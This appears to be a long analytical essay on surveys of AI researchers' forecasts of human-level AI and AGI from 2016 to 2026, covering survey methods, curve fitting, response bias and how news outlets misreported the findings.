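Two surveys of different people can give different results even if nobody has changed their mind. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues reduced this problem in their 2019 survey, published as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by recontacting people who had answered in 2016 as well as surveying a new sample. Grace and colleagues report that the survey went to 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and that 524 (about 20%) took part.

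Zhang and colleagues also changed the question. They defined "human-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as the point when machines could collectively do almost all economically relevant tasks, whereas the AI Impacts definition requires machines to do *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers. A researcher who thinks no machine will ever raise a child well could still name a date for HLMI under Zhang's definition while answering "never" under AI Impacts'. For this reason, AI Impacts considers much of the 2019 data not directly comparable with its own.

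In 2022, AI Impacts contacted everyone who had completed either earlier survey and gave them the questions they had answered before. Only 45 of the roughly 740 respondents in that round were repeat respondents, according to Asterisk. The trend in the table therefore reflects the views of successive groups of authors. The field also grew quickly over these years, and many authors at the 2023 conferences had probably not published anything in 2016.

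### From three answers to one date

Grace and colleagues' date of 2047 isn't a year that most respondents named, or even the middle one. They produced it in five steps:

1. They randomly gave each respondent one of two question formats. In the *fixed-probabilities* format, the respondent says in how many years the milestone will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In the *fixed-years* format, she gives the chance that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.
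2. They told people answering about HLMI to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", and to consider whether machines could do the work, regardless of whether anyone would use them.
3. They removed unusable answers, such as probabilities that fell as the years went by.
4. They fitted a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers.
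5. They averaged everyone's curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%.

The fixed-years version of the HLMI question asks about 40 years instead of 50 because of a mistake in an early survey. The team kept the 40-year figure so that the rounds would stay comparable.

A gamma distribution has two adjustable numbers, a shape *k* and a scale θ. The chance that the milestone arrives around *t* years from now is proportional to *t*^(*k* − 1) × e^(−*t*/θ). The shape determines whether the chance is highest at the start or peaks later, and the scale sets how far the curve stretches over time. Adding up the chances over the next *T* years gives the probability that the milestone arrives within that time. Fitting the curve means choosing *k* and θ so that these probabilities come as close as possible to the respondent's three answers.

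The team averages the probabilities people give for each year. If three people give HLMI a 90%, a 50% and a 10% chance by 2050, their average for 2050 is 50%. Averaging the years would not work, because the team codes "never" as 100 million years. One such answer among the 1,714 about HLMI would push the average date back by 58,000 years.

The average probability that respondents gave for HLMI reaches 50% in 2047, which doesn't mean that half of AI researchers expect it by then. This kind of average can describe an opinion that nobody holds. If half the respondents were certain that HLMI would arrive in 2047 and the other half were certain that it never would, the average would be 50% from 2047 onwards. The actual answers varied widely but weren't split like this.

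As in Müller and Bostrom's poll, respondents also had to leave wars and similar upheavals out of their forecasts. This makes 2047 a worse forecast of what will happen, and quoting it without this condition makes researchers sound more confident than they were.

The question format has a large effect on the forecasts. In 2023, people who answered in the fixed-probabilities format gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, while those who answered in the fixed-years format gave it a 50% chance by 2057. This 17-year gap is larger than the whole change in opinion between 2022 and 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give both formats equal weight because they don't know which is more accurate. Every round used both formats, so the formats don't explain why the forecast date moved earlier.

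### What the curve does to doubt

A fitted gamma curve always rises to 100%, whatever the respondent believes. Consider someone who answers the fixed-years version of the FAOL question with an 8% chance in 10 years, 16% in 20 and 35% in 50. A gamma curve with a shape of 1 and a scale of 116 fits these answers almost perfectly. With that shape, the formula for the chance by year *T* becomes simple:

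Chance by year *T* = 1 − e^(−*T*/116)

It gives 8.3%, 15.8% and 35.0% for the three periods. It also gives 50% after 80 years, 90% after 267 years and 99% after 534 years, although the respondent gave none of these later figures.

She may believe that there is a 60% chance that nobody will ever automate all work and that, if it is possible, there is a 20% chance that it will be feasible within 10 years, 40% within 20 and 87.5% within 50. Multiplying each of these by the remaining 40% gives exactly her three answers. In that case, her probability would never rise above 40%, so she would not consider full automation more likely than not by any year. The analysis nevertheless assigns her a median of 80 years.

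This matters more for FAOL than for HLMI. The average curve for HLMI reaches 50% after 24 years, which is within the period the fixed-years questions cover, so the result depends mostly on respondents' answers. The curve for FAOL reaches 50% after 93 years. Respondents in the fixed-years format gave no estimates for dates more than 50 years away, so their part of the FAOL result relies on the gamma formula. For the respondent in the example, the formula estimates a 55% chance of full automation within 93 years, when she may believe it is at most 40%.

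The fixed-probabilities format has a different problem. It asks for the year in which the chance reaches 90%, and someone who thinks it never will has to write "never" or something similar. Grace and colleagues kept these answers, replacing them in 2022 with the latest year that any other respondent had given, and in 2023 with 100 million years. This was an improvement on Müller and Bostrom, who had left such answers out of their averages.

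Treating "never" as 100 million years works well for someone who writes "never" at all three probability levels. The fitted curve stays near zero over any period of practical interest, which lowers the average as it should. But the substitution distorts the views of a partial doubter, who might see a 10% chance within 10 years and a 50% chance within 60, but write "never" for 90%. No gamma curve passes near all three points, so the fitted curve misrepresents at least one of her answers.

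Even when the analysis treats deniers correctly, readers can tell little from the headline date about how many there are. A date of 2047 means that respondents gave HLMI an average chance of 50% of arriving by then. That average could come from a group in which nobody thought HLMI impossible, or from one in which 10% did and the other 90% gave it an average chance of about 56%. It could even come from a group in which half were deniers and the other half were certain that HLMI would arrive by 2047.

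The surveys therefore don't support headlines that give the share of AI researchers who think AGI is impossible, or that say all of them think it's possible. Grace and colleagues have published the anonymised answers, so someone could start to estimate that share by counting the people who wrote "never" for a 10% chance. Those who wrote it only for a 90% chance are a different group, for the same reason as in Müller and Bostrom's poll.

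The 2023 survey also asked 671 respondents how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. More than half thought they disagreed by "a moderate amount" (46%) or "a lot" (10%), while 44% answered "not much".

### What the reanalysis changes

AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* introduces a second analysis of the same data, by Tom Adamczewski. His report, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, replaces both the gamma curves and the averaging. He also released his code so that others could try different methods.

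Adamczewski uses flexible curves that can pass exactly through all three of a person's answers. A gamma curve often can't, because it has only two adjustable numbers. It fits poorly when someone thinks AGI will come either very soon, if current methods work, or in the distant future, if they don't. A flexible curve can rise steeply, level off for decades and rise again. This is a clear improvement for the period the answers cover, but an analyst still has to decide how the curve continues after the last answer, and can't tell from three answers whether the respondent would assign the remaining probability to the 22nd century or to "never".

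Adamczewski also takes the median of the curves, where Grace and colleagues took the mean. For each year, he takes the middle value of everyone's probabilities. Taking the middle of the years in which people reach a given probability would produce the same result. With means, the two approaches can give different results. He says that he is quite uncertain which way of combining the curves is best here, and that the mean is also a reasonable choice.

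The new curves represent each individual more faithfully, but combining them by the median can completely hide a minority who give HLMI no chance. If 10% of respondents give it no chance, the mean can never rise above 90%, however confident everyone else becomes. The median could reach 100% even if 40% of respondents gave it no chance, just as the medians of the conference polls could hide "never" answers.

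Adamczewski also criticises the earlier analyses for publishing separate results for HLMI and FAOL without a single headline figure. He argues that this made the survey harder to summarise and left room for selective interpretation. He finds evidence that HLMI results have been far more widely reported than FAOL results, so the public has mostly heard the earlier of the two dates.

### 2047 or 2116

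FAOL is reached when, for every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. HLMI applies the same standard to tasks. Both definitions ignore advantages that come simply from being human, such as eligibility for a jury, and both concern what is feasible, regardless of whether employers adopt it.

A job consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. If so, FAOL can't arrive later than HLMI. In every round, however, respondents predicted a later date for FAOL than for HLMI, by 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. The survey assigns its questions at random, so it is very unlikely that the FAOL question happened to go to respondents who expected slower progress in every round.

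Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they list several differences between the questions that might contribute. If respondents understand HLMI and FAOL as the same event, the gap is a very large framing effect.

One difference is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. People answering about FAOL could allow for wars, economic collapse and anything else that might stop research. If any of them did, this must explain some of the gap. It could explain the whole gap only if respondents thought long-lasting disruption was likely, and nothing in their other answers suggests that most of them do.

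Unlike the HLMI question, the FAOL question followed others about specific occupations. Respondents first had to estimate when machines could fully replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has read "every task" and pictured a typical one. This seems the most plausible explanation for a large part of the gap. A direct test would be to ask about the same occupations before the HLMI question and see whether respondents gave later dates.

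Respondents may also have read the questions differently from how the team intended. When Grace and colleagues tested the survey in interviews, it seemed possible that people included physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks. Some may also have answered about the adoption of machines, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. The occupations that respondents named as the last to be automated are some evidence against the first possibility, because those who chose their own kind of desk job probably weren't thinking mainly about physical work. Computer and mathematical work was the most common answer, with 91 responses, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare practitioners and technicians, whose work is much more physical, came third with 56.

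The survey contains a third, indirect estimate. The team asked people how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human-level performance in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far below the 93 years for FAOL. But an estimate for one area, such as speech recognition, leaves out the work of combining all the areas, so it is likely to be too early for AGI as a whole.

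The preprint also contains smaller inconsistencies. Respondents expected AI to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years, three years later than they expected machines to do every task better than people. This isn't strictly a contradiction, since people haven't solved most of those problems either. But it is consistent with other signs that researchers respond to the wording of each question rather than draw on one worked-out forecast.

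A claim about experts can be true or false depending on which of the two questions is used. For example, if AGI means HLMI, all four surveys support the claim that AI researchers consider AGI more likely than not this century, with dates decades before 2100. If it means FAOL, the first three surveys contradict the claim because their dates fall after 2100, and the fourth barely supports it with a date of 2098. Sarma and colleagues list such framing effects among the main limitations of expert surveys. They add that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

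### Researchers who refused or didn't reply

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University and a former president of AAAI, refused to take part in the 2023 survey, much as Dreyfus had refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's survey. He told Scientific American that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who fear that AI will destroy humanity. He also objected that some required respondents to assume that HLMI would be built, which not every researcher accepts.

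He is right that the survey tells people to assume HLMI will exist at some point, and then asks how good or bad it would be for humanity. Grace and colleagues present this as a hypothetical, so someone who thinks HLMI is impossible can still answer. But the published percentages then include her views about an event she doesn't expect, and a reader could easily take them as a sign that she expects it.

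The questions about timing don't contain this assumption, since a respondent can write "never" or give a 0% chance for all three periods. Dietterich's objection therefore doesn't directly challenge the 2047 date. It could affect the date indirectly, because researchers who find part of a survey slanted may decline to take it at all, and the results would then exclude their views on timing.

AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace replies to her critics, gives several reasons to think that few people decline the survey because of their opinions. The 2023 invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Half the respondents saw questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction even as an example. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so the questions evidently drove few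 people away.

Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, a further 492 left without answering anything. They could see only the first three pages, and Grace thinks many had probably left before the third, which is the first to mention extinction. In 2024, the team offered a link where people who declined the survey could explain why, but only twelve used it. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, including long-term risks getting attention at the expense of present problems. Twelve volunteers are far too few to show how common such motives are.

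The response rate isn't unusual. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was only about 10%. A low rate doesn't bias the results if the people who reply think like those who don't. To check this, her team looked up the backgrounds of many researchers who hadn't replied. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to take part as the average researcher, and they expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than others did. Correcting for their absence would make the forecast date slightly earlier.

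Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and gave less extreme predictions about whether AI would turn out well or badly. Since they make up only about a tenth of the authors, their lower participation can't have changed the overall results much.

Enthusiasts for the subject don't seem to have dominated the sample either. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people. Grace's strongest test excluded everyone who had given even moderate thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among the remaining respondents, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similarly bad was still 5%.

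That is a good answer to critics who suspect that worried people inflated the risk figures, but it doesn't test whether people who think AGI impossible are missing from the responses. Someone who considers the subject science fiction has less reason to spend fifteen minutes on the survey than a colleague who finds it interesting, and comparing nationalities or genders wouldn't show that she was missing. An invitation about "the future of AI progress" could put her off even though it doesn't mention risk.

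Suppose that 5% of respondents thought HLMI impossible, and that people with this view were half as likely to reply as everyone else. Their true share among the authors invited would then be about 9.5%. If they were one-third as likely to reply, it would be about 14%. Differences that large would be surprising because the invitation is so vague, and these surveys give no sign of a hidden majority who think HLMI impossible. But, as with the conference polls, a larger sample wouldn't correct the error caused by unequal reply rates.

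The people who build the most advanced systems are probably underrepresented as well. The 2024 survey points out, according to Portfolio, that the leading AI companies have been publishing less and less at the venues from which it draws its names. If researchers at those companies expect AGI sooner than academics do, as their employers' public forecasts suggest, their absence makes the survey's dates later than the field as a whole would give. The missing sceptics would make the dates too early, and nobody knows which group is larger.

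## Surveys of 2025 and 2026 on possibility, method and arrival

The AI Impacts surveys reveal little about how many researchers think AGI is impossible or doubt the methods companies are using. Several surveys published in 2025 and 2026 address these questions more directly, but only one asked the same people about both. Of its 103 respondents, four said AGI cannot be achieved, and 54 said it requires a fundamental breakthrough.

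### The AAAI question about scaling

AAAI polled its community for a report on the future of AI research. A panel of 24 experienced researchers worked on the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, according to Smith's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). Francesca Rossi of IBM Research, then AAAI's president, chaired the panel.

The introduction to AAAI (2025) reports 475 respondents. Of these, 67% were mainly affiliated with academia and 19% worked in corporate research. About 20% were students, and 53% were in North America. The introduction doesn't give the number of people invited, so readers can't calculate a response rate from it.

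In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, social scientists at University College London, report that 76% of respondents considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. These respondents doubted the current method, but the question didn't distinguish those who want a different design from those who think no design will ever work.

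Answers about reasoning give some idea of what many respondents think is missing. AAAI asked what minimum percentage of symbolic, rule-based techniques human-level reasoning would require. Of those who answered, 61.8% said 50% or more, and 38.2% said 25% or less. These figures add up to 100%, so either the question had no option for people who thought no mixture of techniques would be enough, or nobody chose it.

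The same report addresses possibility directly in its chapter on embodied AI, meaning AI that perceives and acts through a physical body such as a robot's. Alan Mackworth of the University of British Columbia, who chaired the chapter, acknowledges that nobody can yet build such an agent with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks, but finds that so far "there seem to be no intrinsic obstacles" to doing it. This is his judgement, not a survey result.

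### How many people the 76% describes

TechSpot presented the 76% as a share of all 475 researchers, but respondents chose which parts of the questionnaire to answer. The report has 17 themes, and the percentages in each chapter cover only the people who picked that theme. Slightly over 55% of respondents picked reasoning and 31% picked embodied AI. AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the chapter on hype, reports that 36% picked its theme. The chapters on hype and embodied AI both include a caution about this self-selection.

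If the AGI theme attracted between 31% and 55% of respondents, as these themes did, about 147 to 261 people answered it. The 76% would then be between 112 and 198 people, or 24% to 42% of everyone who took the survey. Most of the others would have skipped the theme rather than disagreed.

A random sample of 147 respondents would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so a large majority would still doubt that scaling is enough. Self-selection is harder to correct for because it could bias the result in either direction. A theme called "Artificial General Intelligence" might attract both people who hope to build it and people who are tired of hearing about it.

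For three other themes, reasoning, embodied AI and hype, between 72% and 79% of the people who picked the theme said it was relevant to their own research, at least to some extent. If the same was true of AGI, most of those who doubted scaling did research related to AGI. But researchers who study AGI in order to criticise it would also call it relevant.

### Whether AGI is inevitable

O'Donovan and colleagues object that most earlier surveys asked researchers to forecast thresholds or catastrophes, as if researchers had special knowledge of the future. They argue that this hid how diverse and uncertain researchers' opinions are. They count the AAAI survey among the better ones because it asked researchers to reflect on their own field.

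Their own survey ran in June and July 2024. They collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI-related papers to a large preprint site since 2020, and emailed a random sample of 99,516. They report a response rate of 7.6%, counting everyone who began the questionnaire, but the 4,260 responses they analysed came from 4.3% of those invited. The group is broader than the one AI Impacts surveys, since it includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it, though 75% said their jobs mostly involved AI.

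Tech Brew (2025), apparently describing this survey, reported that 51% of respondents thought AI research would inevitably lead to AGI, 24% disagreed and the rest were neutral. Although the question had no time limit, it still called for a prediction, and an unusually strong one, because "inevitably" leaves no room for failure.

The roughly half of respondents who agreed that AGI is inevitable must also think that it is possible, both in principle and in practice. The 24% who disagreed could include many people who deny that AGI is possible, or very few. A researcher who saw a 90% chance that people will eventually build AGI should disagree that it is inevitable, and so should Iris van Rooij, who considers it possible in principle but infeasible.

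The 51% is also compatible with AAAI's 76%, because "AI research" includes methods that nobody has invented yet. A researcher can expect the field to succeed eventually and still think scaling current approaches won't be enough.

### What the forecasting panel predicted

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have strong records of predicting events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the panel's answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

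The institute asked for a metaprediction, which is a forecast of what a group of people will say. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they would expect this, assuming that it happens. For this question, AGI means a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
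- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The standard is human performance in 2025, so workers who improve with the help of AI don't make the test harder. The definition is demanding because it says "every", so a system that surpassed nearly all accountants, programmers and lawyers would fail if it were a mediocre diplomat. It is easier than AI Impacts' HLMI in other ways because it excludes physical work and allows the machine to cost more than a person. A footnote to the same post describes the target as beating "the top human performance", which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile.

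The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median expert expects that agreement by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, but expects agreement by 2047.

A forecaster who gave the median expert's answer to each question would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%, and by 2065 at three-quarters of 80%, or 60%. If her probability rose steadily between those years, it would reach 50% in about 2057, so 2050 should not be read as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. This is only an illustration, because the median answers to separate questions needn't come from the same person.

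### Why the other 20% is not disbelief

The remaining 20% is the median expert's probability of no agreement by 2100, not the share of experts who deny that AGI is possible. Every member of a panel could give that probability without thinking AGI is impossible.

An individual forecaster's 20% also covers many futures in which AGI is possible. Engineers might build it in 2120, governments might ban it, or a company might keep it for internal use instead of making it commercially available. It might cost ten times as much as human labour. Or it might meet every condition while panelists argued about whether it did, as researchers argued about GPT-6 Astra.

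The panel could also wrongly conclude that AGI exists. Someone who thinks AGI is impossible might still answer 30% because she sees a 30% chance that most panelists will one day be persuaded that it exists. If forecasters assume that the panel won't make this mistake, the median expert puts the probability that AGI is impossible at no more than 20%, and possibly close to zero.

The panel's shorter-term forecasts are a reason to treat its dates cautiously. The research group METR estimates the longest software task that an AI model can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a human expert would need. At an 80% success rate, this was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was most of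 the increase that experts had expected for the year, although one fast result doesn't show that 2050 is too late.

### The Cybernews survey of 103 researchers

The online publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, about a month after Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), an article on a Romanian technology site, gives the fullest account of the results. Participants had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including unreviewed preprints. The article doesn't report how Cybernews found them or how many people declined. Of the participants, 43.7% were in Europe, 26.2% in Asia and 21.4% in North America.

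Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. Playtech reports these answers, which correspond to the following numbers of people:

| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| AGI already exists | 22.3% | 23 |
| It will arrive within two years | 24.3% | 25 |
| It will arrive in three to five years | 19.4% | 20 |
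| It cannot be achieved | 3.9% | 4 |

The other 31 people presumably gave later dates or had no opinion. Fifty-four people (52.4%) said reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, 27 (26.2%) said current methods might be enough, and 20 (19.4%) said current methods are enough.

The definition probably helps explain why so many people said AGI exists. "A wide range" of tasks is a much lower standard than every non-physical occupation, and a researcher could think that Astra meets Cybernews's definition but falls far short of the Forecasting Research Institute's.

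Only four of Cybernews's 103 respondents denied that AGI can be achieved, which is too few for a precise estimate of how common that view is. Even if the respondents had been chosen at random, the 95% interval would run from about 1% to 10%. For the 52.4% who want a breakthrough, it would run from about 43% to 62%, so the survey can't show that they are a majority of researchers. Neither interval accounts for bias in who took part, and as in the earlier polls, doubters may have been less likely to reply.

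"Cannot be achieved" could also mean either impossible in principle or impossible in practice, so the four respondents may not agree with one another.

### Doubting the method without denying the possibility

The same 103 people answered both Cybernews questions. Four said that AGI cannot be achieved, and 54 said that it needs a breakthrough. Even if all four were among the 54, the other 50 (about 93%) doubted current methods without ruling AGI out.

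Some respondents who think AGI needs a breakthrough also expect it soon. In total, 68 said that AGI exists already or will arrive within five years, and 54 said that it needs a breakthrough. Because there were only 103 respondents, at least 19 must have given both answers. These 19 were probably among the 45 who expected AGI within five years, since someone who believes that AGI already exists has little reason to say that it still needs a breakthrough. If so, at least two-fifths of those 45 also thought that something fundamental was missing.

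The surveys as a whole fit this pattern, though they can't be combined into a single estimate.

| Survey | Respondents | Question about AGI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI-related papers | Will AI research inevitably lead to it? | 51% agreed, 24% disagreed |
| AAAI, published 2025 | Those of the 475 who answered the question | Will scaling up current approaches produce it? | 76% said unlikely or very unlikely |
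| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Experts on its panel | Will most panelists agree before 2100 that it exists? | Median probability of 80% |
| Cybernews, 2026 | 103 authors of AI papers | Can it be achieved? | 3.9% said no |
| Cybernews, 2026 | The same 103 authors | Does it need a fundamental breakthrough? | 52.4% said yes |

The evidence that many researchers doubt current methods is stronger than the evidence that few deny AGI is possible. Two surveys with different wording and respondents found widespread doubt about methods. Only Cybernews counted people who said that AGI can't be achieved, and its sample was small and perhaps unrepresentative. Müller and Bostrom's older poll also found very few such people, but most of those invited didn't answer.

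### What the AAAI answers can't show about 2026

AAAI published its report in March 2025, so its respondents answered before OpenAI released GPT-5 and at least about 18 months before GPT-6 Astra. Their answers don't show what they would think of scaling after seeing these models.

The AAAI and Cybernews questions are too different for the gap between 76% and 52.4% to show that newer models have changed researchers' minds. A researcher who thinks AGI needs several modest improvements, but nothing fundamental, would doubt scaling in the AAAI survey but would not say a breakthrough is needed in the Cybernews survey. Cybernews also offered a middle answer, that current methods might be sufficient. The samples differed too, with only about a fifth of Cybernews's respondents in North America, compared with more than half of AAAI's.

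The Forecasting Research Institute has better evidence of how opinion changes, because 264 of its experts and superforecasters answered the same question in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. They predicted AI's effect on society by 2040 on a scale where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 10 to the rise of humans. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people changed their forecasts by no more than one level. These modest changes suggest that a year of new models doesn't necessarily change expert opinion much. However, the question was about AI's impact, not the methods behind it, and both rounds came before Astra.

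The meaning of "current AI approaches" has also changed since the AAAI survey. AAAI's chapter on reasoning describes "large reasoning models" as research that was trying to overcome the weaknesses of language models. Respondents could have regarded them as a current approach or as one of the new ideas that AGI would need. If systems descended from them reach AGI, people could disagree about whether the 76% were wrong. A new survey could avoid this problem by listing the techniques that count as current, and asking the same people again would best measure whether they had changed their minds.

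## How reports of expert opinion went wrong

The 2025 AAAI survey led to opposite headlines. eWeek announced that 76% of AI researchers consider AGI an "unrealistic goal", while RTInsights titled its article *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI*. AAAI had complained in the introduction to its report that media coverage of AI research is often contradictory and confusing. Researchers made mistakes too. One well-known researcher drew a conclusion that his own poll didn't support, and one survey team misreported its own question.

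### From "current approaches" to "unrealistic"

AAAI asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI, and 76% of those who answered chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* opens with an accurate sentence about current approaches, but its next sentence describes the 76% as judging the scaling up of large language models (LLMs) instead.

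Language models are only one current approach to AI. Researchers also use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions, and combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* defines "current methods" as all techniques that engineers already know and that involve no "qualitatively new ideas".

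Live Science's version is probably still true, since anyone who doubts that scaling up any current approach will produce AGI should also doubt that scaling up language models will. But it makes the doubt look narrower than it was, because a reader could conclude that the respondents had more confidence in other techniques. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped to organise the AAAI report, gave Live Science a broader explanation. He said that current approaches all involve training "large feedforward circuits", which have to be enormous to represent some concepts even approximately.

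AAAI's finding is easily shortened to a claim about LLMs, though the survey question was broader. One forum writer quoted the finding in full, then admitted to often shortening it to a belief that LLMs won't scale to AGI. The Decoder used the same shorthand in its title, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, but the article correctly refers to existing AI systems.

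Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* keeps "current approaches" but changes "unlikely" to "will not be sufficient". A respondent who gave scaling a 20% chance of success would have called success unlikely without agreeing that scaling will not be sufficient. Gizmodo and Live Science also applied the 76% figure to all 475 respondents, many of whom had probably skipped the AGI questions.

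*Billions of Dollars Down the Drain?* (Ticong, 2025), an eWeek article, changed the finding the most. Its headline omits the respondents' qualification, but its text partly restores it by describing AGI as unrealistic "with the existing transformer-based AI technologies". (The transformer is the neural network design behind most language models.) Ticong then drops the qualification again when discussing the layoffs and market instability that could follow if AGI proves "an unrealistic goal as the AI researchers claim", which presents the respondents' doubt about one method as a rejection of AGI itself.

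| Version | What the researchers doubt | How strongly |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI's finding | Scaling up current approaches | Success is unlikely or very unlikely |
| Gizmodo's text | Scaling up current approaches | It "will not be sufficient" |
| The Decoder's headline | Language models | Most researchers are "skeptical" |
| Live Science's text | Scaling up language models | Success is unlikely or very unlikely |
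| eWeek's headline | AGI, by any method | It is an "unrealistic goal" |

RTInsights made the opposite mistake, but only in its title. The article itself describes "a prevailing skepticism". The title may come from the AAAI report's description of the responses as indicating a "cautious yet forward-moving approach", which Gizmodo quoted. That phrase describes how respondents want researchers to proceed, with attention to safety and ethics. It doesn't show that they are optimistic about reaching AGI.

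The survey also found that 79% of respondents think perceptions of AI's capabilities don't match reality. Live Science attributed this to disappointing returns from scaling, but someone could give the same answer because they think people *underestimate* AI. Henry Kautz, who chaired one of the report's chapters, told Gizmodo that most of the public and the scientific community underestimate the best systems.

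The finding can be reported in one sentence without any of these changes. In *Startups and academics clash*, Barfield (2025) reported for the news agency AFP that over three-quarters of respondents considered scaling up current approaches unlikely to produce AGI. But his preceding sentence slightly overstates the result by treating it as the view of most academics in the field.

### Thousands of predictions and "when, not if"

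Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* reported that the arrival of AGI is "a matter of when, not if", according to an analysis of thousands of expert opinions by AIMultiple, the consultancy whose forecasts Tristan Greene also used in The Stack. Its principal analyst, Cem Dilmegani, collected about 8,600 predictions made by scientists, AI experts and entrepreneurs between 2009 and 2023. Part of the analysis averaged the results of ten surveys of 5,288 researchers and other experts, which gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence at some point between 2040 and 2061.

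These predictions are too different to count as 8,600 answers to one question. Survey respondents answer because a researcher asked them, but entrepreneurs who predict AGI in public choose to do so and may be trying to attract investors. Someone making a prediction in 2009 had never seen a modern language model. The article also treats "superhuman intelligence", "human-level intelligence" and "the technological singularity" (usually a name for runaway technological change) as the same event.

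Even the averages depend on how the surveys were weighted, which the article doesn't explain. It mentions a 2023 survey of 2,778 scientists, the third AI Impacts survey. If that was one of the ten, it supplied more than half of the 5,288 people and would dominate any average that counted each person equally. Weighting each survey equally would instead make a poll of a few dozen people count as much as one of thousands.

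A more basic problem with the "when, not if" conclusion is that asking people for a date filters out those who don't expect AGI. Suppose 100 researchers are asked on a questionnaire in which year AGI will arrive, and 20 of them think it never will. If those 20 leave the question blank, all 80 answers are years, and an analyst will find that everyone who made a prediction expects AGI. The analyst would find the same if 90 had left it blank.

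The missing answers also make the typical date earlier. If the 80 dates fall one per year from 2031 to 2110, their median is between 2070 and 2071. Counting the other 20 people as answering later than 2110 would move the median to between 2080 and 2081. Collections of public predictions probably leave out even more doubters, since someone who thinks AGI will never arrive has no date to announce. Some surveys accept "never" as an answer, but an average of their median dates doesn't show how many people gave it.

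A 50% chance by 2061 also doesn't mean that AGI is certain. The other 50% includes both later dates and the possibility that AGI never arrives. Live Science itself mentions that in 2019 some scientists had predicted AGI by 2060 "or possibly never at all". The article's reasons for thinking AGI certain, such as growing computing power and quantum computers, are about technology and don't show how many experts are certain.

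The article also made the forecasts sound earlier than they were. Its introduction says scientists generally expect the singularity before 2040, although AIMultiple's average put the 50% point between 2040 and 2061. It then says the 2023 survey suggested AGI would arrive "by 2040 at the latest". *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, correctly gives that survey's result as a 50% chance by 2047. Live Science may have taken 2040 from the half of respondents given the fixed-probabilities format, but they gave HLMI only an even chance of arriving by then.

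### Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows

Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, thought news coverage exaggerated the long-term dangers of AI. He blamed Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the expert surveys it cited. In March 2016, AAAI sent an anonymous question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers honoured for significant contributions to AI, usually over at least ten years. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when "we will achieve" it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 fellows (41%) replied.

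| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

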